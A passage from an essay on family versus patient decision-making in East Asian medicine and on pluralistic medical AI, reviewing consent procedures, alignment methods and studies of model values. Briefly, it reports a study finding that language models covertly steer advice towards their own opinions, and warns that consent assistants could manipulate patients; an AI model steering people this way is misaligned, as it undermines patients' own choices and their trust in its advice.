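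South Korea has had a national law on patient directives since 2018, with official forms and a registry. If a patient has a valid registered directive, doctors should follow it and the family can't override it. Relatives decide only when there is no such directive. Authority goes first to the spouse, then to children and other descendants, then to parents and other ancestors, and finally to siblings. Relatives of the same rank must agree.

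Luo and colleagues propose one procedure for both countries. A patient with capacity decides for herself, and what she says now replaces anything she wrote before. If she loses capacity, doctors work through three layers in order.

Layer 1 is the patient's own directive. Staff confirm that it is genuine, that she hasn't revoked it and that it covers the treatment. Relatives can supply facts, such as that she later changed her mind, but their objections don't change who decides. In an example set in Korea, a 75-year-old man with metastatic cancer is in intensive care and can't make decisions. The registry holds his directive refusing chemotherapy. His children didn't know about it and demand the best available treatment. An ethics committee meets the family to mediate, and the doctors then follow the directive.

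Layer 2 is a proxy the patient appointed, who must decide as the patient would have, whatever the proxy prefers. Luo and colleagues imagine a 68-year-old woman who has had a severe stroke. Her husband wants her to have a feeding tube, but her daughter, the proxy, refuses it because her mother always rejected long-term artificial feeding. The ethics committee checks the daughter's authority and reasons, and her decision stands.

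Layer 3, the family, applies when there is neither a directive nor a proxy. A 90-year-old man with dementia left a note that reads "don't let me suffer". His son takes it to mean that all life-prolonging treatment should stop, but his daughter insists on full care. The committee uses the note as evidence of his values and negotiates a trial of treatment, with agreed conditions for ending it.

The final step turns the decision into medical orders and records who decided, on what basis and when. The procedure also requires staff to look for a directive within 30 to 60 minutes of stabilising an emergency patient, or within two hours of admission to a ward. Otherwise, doctors could defer to the family by not looking for one. Doctors may treat first only if the patient's life is in immediate danger, they have no verified directive to hand, and the treatment is necessary and reasonably reversible.

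A directive's force still depends on where the patient is treated. In Chinese cities without a rule like Shenzhen's, under the procedure, a directive counts as strong evidence but not as an order, and doctors must have an ethics consultation before they withdraw treatment in a high-risk conflict. Zhao and colleagues' 97-year-old patient had told his geriatrician that he didn't want a breathing tube. In Shenzhen, the geriatrician could have filmed him saying so and noted it in his record, and the hospital would have had to comply. Elsewhere, the recording would at least have given his doctors evidence to weigh against his son's insistence.

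Luo and colleagues answer the charge that all this imposes Western values by arguing that honouring a directive often protects the relationships that produced it. They add that grief, guilt and social pressure can lead relatives to misjudge what a patient wanted. The first point is fair when a directive grew out of family conversations. But in their Korean example, the man's children had never heard of his directive, so the doctors have to rely on his own authority.

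The procedure also works poorly for some patients who trust their families completely. Mrs. Kim, the Korean American woman in Frank and colleagues' study, didn't want machines to prolong her life but wanted her children to be free to ask for them. If she made her children her proxies and they requested a ventilator, the procedure would send the case to an ethics consultation because the request went against her known preference. She could prevent this by writing that her children may decide as they think best, even against her own preference. A form with that option might also suit Japan, where surveys from the 1990s cited in *Autonomy in Japan* found that many people disliked written directives and preferred to entrust emergency decisions to their families.

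So far, the evidence that the procedure works comes from a desk exercise in which two of the researchers worked separately through 12 scenarios. They took the same path in 10. They differed over whether refusing "mechanical ventilation" covers a short period after an operation, and whether "no prolonged suffering" rules out a feeding tube. With a checklist for such questions, they agreed on all 12. This suggests the rules can be applied consistently, but nobody knows yet whether a tired emergency doctor could follow them while a family argues at the bedside.

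### What a language model could add

Asking every patient takes time that clinicians seldom have, and the answers may call for different kinds of conversation. The physicians Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four kinds. A paternalistic doctor judges what is best for the patient and steers her towards it. An informative doctor gives her the facts and lets her choose. An interpretive doctor also helps her work out what she values. A deliberative doctor acts more like a friend or teacher, and may try to persuade her that some health-related values are worthier than others.

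In *Which AI doctor would you like to see*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could let patients choose among these styles. They gave GPT-4 the case of a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer and the Emanuels' description of each style, and had it write a conversation in each. The paternalistic doctor told her to have the whole breast removed. The informative one listed the options with their risks and benefits. The interpretive one learned that she was recently divorced and wanted to keep working and be there for her children, and drew up a plan that avoided chemotherapy if possible. The deliberative one discussed her priorities and recommended removing only the tumour, followed by radiation.

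GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines as well as the doctor's, so the demonstration can illustrate style but not how real patients would fare. Even the style is doubtful in one case, because the deliberative doctor was supposed to argue for some values over others but mostly asks the patient which she prefers, at least in the published extracts. Newer models could surely do better. A more lasting problem is that the paternalistic and deliberative conversations ended with different operations. A patient who thinks she is only choosing how the AI talks to her may also be choosing her surgery, and someone should tell her that. Zohny and colleagues themselves warn that such a system could reinforce a patient's biases or manipulate her.

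All four models also describe one doctor and one patient, so a choice among them would leave out the mother's choice about her son. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) include the family in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*. They point out that nobody buys a house after one conversation with the estate agent. People consult websites, relatives and a lawyer, and this "scaffolding" helps them reach a decision of their own. Allen and colleagues think Western patients are much like everyone else in this respect, "individualists in theory but not in practice".

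The proposed consent process has four phases. A doctor first discusses the patient's goals and values with her and introduces the system. She then talks to a clinically validated AI application at home, for as long as she likes. The application writes a report of her questions and concerns, and flags any sign that she hasn't understood, lacks capacity or isn't choosing freely. Finally, the doctor reads the report, discusses the gaps with her and confirms her consent.

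In the second phase, she could set how directly the system speaks about her diagnosis, how much her family takes part and which information they receive. The system could also prepare a guide for a family discussion or help her distinguish advice from pressure. How reliably models act on patients' stated wishes needs to be tested.

Allen and colleagues recognise that patients may click through the conversation as they do with terms and conditions, or trust the machine more than themselves, and that a text-only system can miss distress that a doctor would see. They also suggest starting from defaults based on regional and demographic patterns, which the patient could then adjust. This is harmless if the defaults affect only the choice of metaphors. But if they determine whether a son hears the news before the patient does, the system is again inferring the patient's wishes from details such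 as a surname, and patients who never learn that the setting exists can't change it.

### Waivers that may not be free

A woman might say "let my son decide" because she trusts him, or because she would be punished at home for any other answer. Alfahmi describes patients who see no choice but to accept the authority of male relatives, or who fear violence if they upset the family. Asking in private helps, provided the conversation really is private. An AI assistant that sends its questions to a phone can't tell who is holding the phone, so staff should confirm in person any waiver that hands a serious decision to someone else.

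Patients may also need a way to refuse without open defiance. Alfahmi cites an account of living kidney donation in Saudi Arabia in which doctors sometimes invent a medical excuse so that a reluctant donor can back out without losing face. A hospital that asks everyone the same questions can instead truthfully tell the son that its rule is to follow each patient's answer and keep it confidential, so his mother never has to say that she turned him down.

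Speaking in private can't undo a lifetime of deference. The *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* entry discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves house for his career and counts her interests as less important than his. Nobody threatens her, and she would say the same with him out of the room. The entry also covers adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they have learned they can't have.

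Philosophers disagree about whether such a woman's waiver would be her own. Under procedural theories, it would be if she has reflected on her deference and endorses it, or could do so. Under strongly substantive theories, nobody can autonomously prefer subservience, even after reflection. Uma Narayan defends a much less demanding test, under which a normal adult chooses autonomously unless she has a serious impairment or somebody literally coerces her.

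Something close to Narayan's test seems right for a hospital, even if it is too thin to be a complete theory of autonomy. A doctor who rejected the Deferential Wife's waiver would have to force information on her for the sake of her independence, and would be one more person overruling her. Staff have less drastic options. They can ask her why she wants her husband to decide, tell her plainly that other patients choose differently, and limit the waiver to one decision and ask again before the next. An AI application could spend more time on this than most clinics can. But if it kept asking until she gave a more independent answer, it too would be pressuring her.

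### Is this individual autonomy after all?

Ruiping Fan objects that asking the mother already puts the individual in charge, and the same objection applies to letting each patient choose who decides. Allen and colleagues explicitly say that competent patients should remain the final authority. Alfahmi agrees in substance, as do Luo and colleagues.

The objection is correct, and defenders of this position should admit it. In theory, letting each patient choose is a form of individual consent that readily accepts waivers. In practice, the default is different, and the Russian woman would have noticed. Under the single standard, the hospital tells the mother her diagnosis unless she has said otherwise. When each patient chooses, the hospital finds out what she wants before it tells anybody, and it treats "my son will decide" as an ordinary answer that needs no justification.

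A family that the patient would choose anyway loses very little, though some will find the question rude. Families lose authority only when the patient, asked in private, says that she would rather know. Fan can argue that these families have been wronged, but agreeing with him means believing that the patient's answer shouldn't count even after she has given it.

Some patients will give no answer. The mother may shrug, or say that the doctor should decide whom to tell. The hospital then still needs a default, and relational autonomy doesn't supply one. While nothing urgent depends on her answer, the doctor can wait and ask again. Once a treatment decision is due, somebody has to talk to her about it. The doctor could start with what she needs to know to make the choice, and tell her the rest if she asks.

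## The case for AI that works with several ethical frameworks

If the mother doesn't state a preference, the hospital needs a default, and thoughtful people disagree about what it should be. Pluralists think a medical AI shouldn't settle that disagreement by itself. They want it to reason from several ethical frameworks and show users that there is more than one.

### Disagreement, ranking and scale

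Even doctors with similar training disagree about hard cases. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians in the United States 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that served different principles. In 24 of the 50, neither option won more than 70% of the votes. Most of the physicians came through US academic medical centres, so a worldwide panel would probably have split more.

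Since disagreement doesn't prove that nobody is right, the pluralist adds that no neutral ranking could settle the matter, because anyone who ranks principlism's four principles relies on a view that other reasonable people reject. This is plausible for the question of whether the mother or her family should hear first, but less so for the ulcer story, since a universalist can condemn a lie to a competent patient without ranking all four principles.

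The argument from scale is more specific to AI. A doctor with firm opinions affects a few thousand patients. Chandak and colleagues point out that those patients hear other views through second opinions and discussions within the care team, but that patient-facing AI has no such safeguards. Each model they tested nearly always repeated its own recommendation, even where physicians disagreed. If one system handled a million requests like the son's, and its default was wrong for three mothers in ten, it would fail 300,000 of them.

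In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) trace part of the problem to training. Developers commonly adjust a model to fit people's average preference, which treats disagreement as noise. But if one patient wants every detail and another wants none, a vague, partial disclosure suits neither.

### What li asks of bioethics

In *Lessons from li* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2025), Jecker and Chung make a cultural argument for pluralism. They call mainstream bioethics WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They cite a count of 4,029 articles in nine bioethics journals from 1990 to 2003, 59% of which came from the United States. They argue that when international guidelines present Western values as universal, Western thinkers get too much credibility and everyone else too little, which they consider an injustice in itself.

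Their remedy draws on *li*, the Confucian virtue of ritual propriety. Li covers ceremonies and the everyday manners through which people learn whether others respect them. Bioethicists who practised li would treat colleagues from other traditions with tolerance, humility and civility, and would write guidelines that include several traditions' values. They would have to accept that equally capable people hold those values, but would not have to adopt them.

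The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health lists protecting autonomy as the first of six principles. In *Confucian-inspired global bioethics* (2025), a post on the journal's blog, Jecker and Chung ask the organisation to add that AI operates within social relationships, and that relationships between people and AI have value. That amendment would do little for the mother, whose important relationship is with her son. Li itself is more useful here because it directs attention to how the assistant words a refusal, whom the doctor greets first and whether the family has somewhere to sit.

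Manners don't settle who should hear the diagnosis, though. Jecker and Chung say that when values can't be reconciled, pluralists look for compromises that draw on several traditions. Telling the mother and son together would be a real compromise about timing, but there is no compromise between telling her she has cancer and telling her she has an ulcer. Jecker and Chung are more convincing when they deny that pluralism leads to relativism. Someone can believe that autonomy and family harmony both matter, and that neither reduces to the other, and still think it wrong to lie to her.

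### Three ways for a system to be pluralistic

Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism, which would produce very different assistants.

A model shows **Overton pluralism** if its response to a question covers all the reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for instance for safety. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies a public finds acceptable at a given time.

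Given the son's message, such an assistant might write to the doctor: "The patient's son wants her result sent to him and wants her to be told it is an ulcer. On an individual-consent view, she gets the result first, and he gets it if she agrees. On a family view, you could meet the family before she hears. On a patient-choice view, you could ask her how she wants to receive results. Hospital policy rules out giving her a false diagnosis." This note should go only to the doctor. If the son received it, he could reasonably infer bad news, and he would know which view to invoke.

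A poorly drawn window gives a fringe opinion the same space as a common one, which creates false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. A list can also be slanted without leaving anything out, if one option is presented with better arguments than the others, and a doctor may not notice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions, although its measure of a model's stance has yet to be checked against human labels.

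**Steerable pluralism** means that someone can set the model to a chosen value, framework or population, and its answer faithfully reflects that setting. The assistant declines both of the son's requests when set to individual consent, but proposes a family meeting before anyone tells his mother when set to family-determination.

The setting has to be fairly precise. "Family-determination" alone doesn't settle the ulcer question, and Fan's own texts support different answers to it. A setting such as "Korean American" is worse. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide differences among the people they describe, and that members of a population may disagree even when the setting is clear.

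**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer at the same rate as a specified population. An assistant matched to the Korean Americans in the Los Angeles survey would favour telling the mother 47% of the time and concealment the other 53%. It could therefore give opposite advice about two women with the same illness and wishes.

Suppose the survey answers were also what each woman wanted for herself. If the assistant answered at random in those proportions, it would match a given woman's wish with probability 0.47² + 0.53², or about 50%. A rule of never telling would match 53% of them. Among the European Americans, 87% of whom favoured telling, random answers would match 77% and a rule of always telling would match 87%. On average, answering in proportion to a population's opinions never matches individuals' wishes more often than following its majority, and asking each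 woman would do better than either. The son could also exploit the randomness by asking repeatedly. If the assistant drew a fresh answer each time, he would have about a 90% chance of getting the answer he wanted at least once in three tries.

A random draw involves no reasons that the mother could question. A defender could say that chance already affects care, since much depends on which doctor is on duty, but she can question that doctor's reasons, and the doctor can change course on learning something about her. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say that randomness is unwelcome where a system's behaviour needs tight control. They recommend distributional pluralism mainly for modelling populations, and a hospital might sensibly use it to predict how a community would receive a new consent form.

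### Putting several models on a panel

Developers can also give each view its own model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier design called Modular Pluralism, in which models trained on different communities comment on a question and another model merges their comments into one answer. *VITAL* (2025) tested this design on health questions that involve conflicts of values, using a set that *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) reports as 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. For every model tested, simply instructing one model covered the range of views better than Modular Pluralism did.

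A panel of AI personas can instead debate and vote. For *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) built ADEPT, a system in which six personas make opening statements, rebut one another and vote by secret ballot. They had to choose a rule for sharing 32 ventilators among 58 patients. The first panel had a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a virtue ethicist, a consequentialist, a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. For the second debate, Zohny replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a Kantian and a legal adviser.

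Both panels voted four to two for the same rule, which ranks patients by prognosis, breaks ties with a weighted lottery and forbids taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another. But three of the four personas who sat on both panels changed their votes. The nurse and the consequentialist joined the majority, the consequentialist because it now counted lawsuits and lost public trust as harms, while the virtue ethicist moved to the minority. The vote totals alone would not show that changing the panel's members had made a difference.

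Zohny ran each debate only once, with some randomness in the model's replies, so part of the movement may be due to chance. One model, OpenAI's o3, also played every part, so the participants may have shared the same biases. Chandak and colleagues consider juries of different models, but note that choosing the members and weighting their votes also involve value judgments.

For the son's message, a report of the panel's disagreement would be more useful than its vote. A universalist, a defender of patient choice and a Confucian who accepts the double veto would all refuse to write the ulcer note. They would disagree only about what should happen before the mother hears. The doctor could then reject the lie with some confidence and concentrate on the timing. If the hospital added a persona who defended benevolent deception, the panel would no longer agree, even though the mother's case was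 the same.

### Negotiating a compromise

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, try to get models to agree. They trained eight models on World Values Survey answers from eight countries, including the United States, Iraq, China and Denmark, then had two of them negotiate over a contested topic.

Each side starts with a few guidelines and spreads its emphasis equally among them. The program scores each guideline by

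U = αC + βA + γN

where C is its similarity to that side's original position, A is its similarity to the other side's current guidelines, and N is higher the less it repeats that side's earlier proposals. The three weights are in the ratio 5:5:2. The program measures similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

The program next looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of weightings from which neither side can raise its score by changing only its own weights. In each round, each side states its position, reviews the other's, drafts new guidelines and adds the best one if it raises that side's score. The rounds continue until neither side drafts a guideline that would raise its score, and the final weights are the consensus.

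One of the worked examples is about the conflict between personal autonomy and family decisions. The question is whether parents in societies that value group harmony should have full control over their children's upbringing, including their careers and relationships.

| Side and guideline | Start | After one round of proposals | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking: respect personal autonomy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
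| English-speaking: always prioritise individual rights | – | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| English-speaking: respect diverse family models | – | – | 0.17 |
| African-Islamic: respect family decisions | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| African-Islamic: balance autonomy with empathy | – | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| African-Islamic: consider cultural values and individual freedoms | – | – | 0.60 |

The family side moved much further than the autonomy side. That may not be typical, since the English-speaking model gave up its position in another example, about criticising a foreign country's immigration policy. Zhang and colleagues also report that their compromises were more even than those from ordinary debate, in which the models drifted towards American views. Any panel that relies on debate could drift in the same way.

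The two closing statements still differ on the role of parents. The English-speaking model's statement is that parents should not have full control, while the African-Islamic model's is that they should have "significant influence", tempered by the child's aspirations. Both statements recommend balancing autonomy with cultural sensitivity.

A clinician couldn't do much with that guideline. The son could cite it to justify hiding the result, and his mother could cite it to justify being told. It doesn't specify who hears first or whose answer prevails if they disagree. The topic is also a poor match, since it concerns parents' power over children and here a son wants power over his mother. But I suspect a medical topic would have produced something similar, because the score rewards guidelines for resembling both sides' wording and not for giving usable instructions. That favours phrases such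 as "balance autonomy with empathy".

The method might do better if the two sides bargained over concrete steps, such as whether the family meets the doctor first, how many days they may wait and whether anyone may give a false diagnosis. Even then, the mother would not take part herself. The models represent national survey answers, and she may not share her country's typical opinion.

### How far a model can be steered

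Steerable pluralism requires the model to adopt the chosen framework, not just its vocabulary. Current evidence suggests that plain written instructions work better for this than adjustments inside the model, though neither is fully reliable.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, compared steering vectors for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state while it writes. Xu and Sun built the first by recording the difference between the model's state under a neutral instruction and under an instruction to reason as a Kantian, who judges an act by the rule it follows. They built the second for utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. They then scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 on each kind of reasoning.

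Written instructions raised the requested framework's score and lowered its rival's, moving the two apart by 0.75 to 1 point. The vectors moved both scores similarly, and the Kantian and utilitarian vectors sometimes produced identical answers. Xu and Sun conclude that the vectors mostly encode a general request to apply some ethical framework. They tested three small models, and did not test family-determination or individual consent. Still, a hospital that bought a "family-centred" control built from such vectors might find that it only makes the assistant moralise more.

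*Where Paths Split* (2026) offers finer control by letting a user set the proportions of utilitarian and duty-based reasoning. But a blend of 70% and 30% is hard to interpret when the decision is yes or no, such as whether the assistant should send the diagnosis to the son.

Instructions work well when they state a clear trade-off. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) told models how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital needlessly. If a missed emergency is r times as bad, the model should send anyone whose chance of an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + r), which is 50% when r is 1 and about 9% when r is 10. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratio closely. Claude models adjusted their decisions in the right direction but not far enough, and the smallest models without reasoning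 hardly adjusted theirs. When no ratio was stated, each model behaved as if it had its own, and these implied ratios varied widely.

A hospital could define a similar ratio for disclosure, comparing the harm of hiding a diagnosis from a patient who wants it with the harm of telling a patient who doesn't. But this ratio reflects only the patient's wishes, so a defender of family authority would reject it whatever its value.

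Results are weaker for values that patients state in ordinary words. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, added patient statements, such as a preference for quality over length of life, to two clinical cases. Four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of treatment aggressiveness. Statements about autonomy moved them least. That may not be a failure, because a patient who wants to make her own decisions hasn't asked for milder treatment. The study is only a pilot, since it used two cases and the models rated their own advice. Still, it shows why a hospital should check what a steered assistant recommends, because the assistant may mention the family without changing its recommendation.

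The hospital would also have to check the setting in every language it serves. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used prompts to push models towards individual rights or government power in English, Romanian and Chinese. Gemma 3 27B's answers shifted readily in all three, while Claude Sonnet 4's shifted less readily in some languages than in others. An AI with the same setting could therefore treat Chinese-speaking and English-speaking families differently, even if nobody intended it.

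### Who chooses the frameworks?

A critic can object that pluralism only moves the disputed choice to an earlier stage, because someone must decide which frameworks the system includes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that whoever judges which views are reasonable determines whose range of views a test measures.

Developers could truthfully describe their products as pluralistic yet include different answers, depending on whose views they count. Suppose they include any answer about who should decide on life support that at least 30% of people accept. In the Los Angeles figures, counting only the European Americans would include the patient deciding (65%) but not the family (21%), while counting only the Korean Americans would include the family (57%) but not the patient (28%). Pooling all four groups equally would include both.

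Pluralists can reply that a developer who builds in one framework has also chosen which frameworks to allow. A pluralist developer can at least publish the list of frameworks, the threshold and the people consulted, so that patients' groups can contest them. This is a fair reply, but pluralists still need to exclude some views. Alfahmi's example of a Saudi husband who forces his wife to have a caesarean also reflects a view about who decides. A rule that excludes this view, such as "nobody may treat a competent patient against her will", has to apply whichever framework the user selects. A workable pluralism therefore needs a few universal rules, and pluralists and universalists disagree about how many.

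Weights are harder to defend. A panel vote gives every member equal weight, and the negotiation method gives equal weight to loyalty to one's own position and acceptance by the other side. If Fan is right that self-determination and family-determination are incommensurable, no set of weights is correct. Sorensen and colleagues concede that methods for trading off values don't fit that view. Laying the frameworks side by side requires no weights, which is a good reason to prefer it, though it may not help a busy doctor decide.

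### Who holds the controls?

A system that can adopt any permitted framework will adopt the one its controller prefers. A health ministry might set every assistant in the country to family-determination because consultations are shorter when one person speaks for the family. A woman who wanted her own results would then face the same obstacle in every hospital. Zhang and colleagues warn that people could use automated cultural negotiation to entrench majority views and silence minorities.

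Dividing the controls would be better than making the system impossible to steer, which would lock in the preferences of whoever built it. The law and the hospital could set the rules that no user can switch off, and the patient could control what happens to her own information. Clinicians could consult other frameworks but not use them to change the patient's setting, and the system could log every change.

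With the controls divided this way, the mother's answer settles the matter once she gives one, as it does when each patient chooses who decides. The other frameworks still help when she hasn't answered, when an ethics committee is writing a policy, or when a doctor can't understand why a loving son would ask for a lie. A doctor who reads the case for family decision-making before phoning the son will probably have a better conversation with him, even if his mother then asks to hear everything herself.

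## Do current models favour individual autonomy?

A hospital needs to know how a model behaves by default before changing its settings. Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether models favour individual autonomy. Models that advised people on family conflicts tended to favour the individual, while models that played a doctor gave patients' autonomy less weight than American physicians did. Both results could be true, because advising someone about her own life is a different task from recommending a treatment. But the study of family advice seems to have used the wrong survey questions for comparison, so its headline figures are unreliable. Neither study tested models on who should be told a diagnosis.

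### Personal advice in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents who need support.

The imagined users came from ten countries. For nine of these, each model received every dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American version was in English and named no country. This produced 840 answers. The paper's tables list nine languages, but its abstract gives the number as seven.

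Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores and subtracted a score for that country's values, based on World Values Survey interviews from 2017 to 2022. A positive gap was supposed to mean that the advice was more individualist than the values of the people it was for.

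The average gap was +0.76 points, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Japan was the only country with a negative gap, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. The table shows seven of the ten countries, with approximate gaps calculated from scores in the paper's appendix.

| Users' country | Average score of the advice | Gap from the survey score |
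|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | about +1.2 |
| China | 3.65 | about +1.2 |
| India | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | +0.68 |
| United States | 4.23 | about +0.6 |
| Japan | 3.68 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata describes the gap as largest for Nigeria and India, but by these figures Russia and China rank between the two. The models also came out as more individualist than Americans and Germans, so "Western-style" doesn't quite describe their advice.

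Naming the country usually affected scores more than changing the language. When the prompt was already in Spanish, adding "I am from Mexico" lowered the average score from 4.05 to 3.52. The equivalent sentence lowered the Chinese score from 3.95 to 3.50, but slightly raised the scores for Brazil and Germany. A son who wanted a more family-centred answer might get one by saying he is from Mexico or China, even if he isn't.

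To isolate the effect of language, Jeripity Venkata compared English and local-language prompts that named the same country. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language, Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not differ significantly. Both effects are small, and after a correction for testing three models, Gemini's would no longer be significant and Claude's would be borderline.

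Two of the ten dilemmas are about health care. In one, a doctor has recommended therapy for severe anxiety, but the patient's family presses them not to go. In the other, a patient is uneasy about a prescribed treatment and has read about an approach that seems better, but the doctor dismisses the concern and the family says that questioning doctors is inappropriate. Both were among the eight dilemmas on which the models' advice was clearly more individualist than the survey score. The advice was clearly less individualist on only one dilemma, about challenging a manager, where the models tended to advise caution.

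### The wrong survey questions

Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to a numbered question in the World Values Survey. In the survey's own questionnaire, four of the five numbers belong to questions on subjects that don't match the paper's labels.

| Question number | Label in the paper | What interviewers asked about | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Parents' choice of degree; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor |
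| 75 | Gender | Confidence in universities | A wife's career |
| 45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women | Eldest child abroad; reporting a relative |
| 6 | Religion | How important religion is in one's life | Therapy and family shame; a religious event or a career opportunity |

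In the survey's American data file, the question about divorce is number 185 (World Values Survey, 2024). The country scores suggest that the study used data from the wrong questions, rather than only misnumbering the right ones in the paper. On "authority", China scores 1.00, the collectivist extreme, and Mexico scores 5.00. These scores fit trust in government much better than attitudes to parents, managers and doctors. If they do measure trust in government, the study rated people as more individualist about questioning their doctor the less they trusted their government.

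The scale has another fault. According to the paper, a score of 1.00 or 5.00 means that a country's average answer was at the end of the survey's scale, which could happen only if every respondent there gave the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation rescaled the averages so that the lowest-scoring country got 1 and the highest-scoring got 5. A survey score of 3 would then show a country's position relative to the others, while a judge's score of 3 means balanced advice, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning.

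The result for Japan depends heavily on these scores. The models' advice to Japanese users averaged 3.68, almost the same as their advice to Chinese users. The gap is negative because Japan has survey scores of 5.00 on the questions labelled "divorce" and "religion". The "divorce" question was actually about respect for authority, so the study offers little support for the claim that the models' picture of Japan is outdated.

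The figure for Nigeria has a further problem, because a third of the answers behind it came from prompts that didn't indicate the user was Nigerian. The study used English there, so the version that named no country was identical to the prompt American users sent. Excluding those answers would reduce the gap only to about +1.7, but the remaining gap would still rest on the same survey questions.

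The judges are also a weak point. Their scores correlated at 0.575, so one judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. Both judges knew the user's country, which could have affected what they considered individualist, and they scored each answer without seeing the dilemma. They may also share the individualist lean they were scoring, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges. Ratings by native speakers from each country would be a better test.

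Without the survey, the results support a more modest finding, that the advice leaned towards individualism on average. It averaged about 3.8 on the judges' scale, where 3 is balanced, and DeepSeek-V3 also rated its support for personal autonomy at about 4.6 out of 5. The advice to Indian users was close to balanced, at 3.04. In a 2023 study that Jeripity Venkata cites, Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT a 24-question survey of cultural values in five languages and found high individualism in all of them.

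The comparison between the doctor and the manager is also still valid, because both dilemmas used the same survey question and any error in it cancels out. The models were more inclined to support a patient who questioned a doctor than an employee who questioned a manager. That is some evidence of support for patients, but this patient already knows the diagnosis and will make the decision. A model could encourage her to seek a second opinion and still agree to send another patient's test result to that patient's son.

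### How VALUEPRISM infers priorities from choices

The 50 dilemmas on which Chandak and colleagues' physicians disagreed belong to a test called VALUEPRISM. The researchers infer a decision-maker's priorities from its choices, because the choices of both doctors and models can conflict with their stated principles.

GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, drawing on dilemmas in the biomedical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60, and edited 24 of the 50 they kept. Each case offers two options, and hidden tags record whether an option promotes each of the four principles (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0).

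In one case, a doctor can involuntarily hold a patient during a psychiatric emergency. According to the tags, the hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Suppose the alternative is discharge, which promotes autonomy, violates nonmaleficence, and neither promotes nor violates beneficence or justice.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
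| Involuntary hold | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Discharge (supposed) | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Difference | −2 | +1 | +2 | −1 |

The method multiplies each difference by the weight the decision-maker gives that principle and adds the results:

log-odds of choosing the hold = −2w(A) + w(B) + 2w(N) − w(J)

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive log-odds favour the hold. A single choice can't reveal four weights, since a doctor who chooses the hold might care little about autonomy or a great deal about harm. The researchers therefore look for the weights that best fit the choices in all 50 cases together. They then turn the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

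share of a principle = exp(w / 0.262) ÷ the sum of exp(w / 0.262) over all four principles

The constant was set to 0.262 because that value best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. Someone who weighted all four principles equally would give each 25%.

We can use the published shares to calculate the method's predictions for the psychiatric case. We set the weight of justice at 0, which doesn't affect the predictions because the four differences add up to zero. The physicians' pooled weights are then about 0.32 for autonomy, 0.21 for beneficence and 0.04 for nonmaleficence. These give log-odds of −0.64 + 0.21 + 0.08 = −0.35, or a 41% chance of choosing the hold. GPT-5.2's corresponding weights are about −0.22, 0.41 and −0.04, which give log-odds of 0.44 + 0.41 − 0.08 = 0.77, or a 68% chance.

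GPT-5.2's 6.1% share for autonomy is calculated from weights and isn't the percentage of cases in which it sided with the patient. The formula turns fairly small differences in weight into large differences in share.

### Less weight on autonomy than the physicians gave it

In January 2026, the researchers put every case to each of 12 models ten times, asking them to answer as an experienced physician. In about four-fifths of the cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. A typical model was just as consistent when the researchers no longer told the models they had to choose, and about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options.

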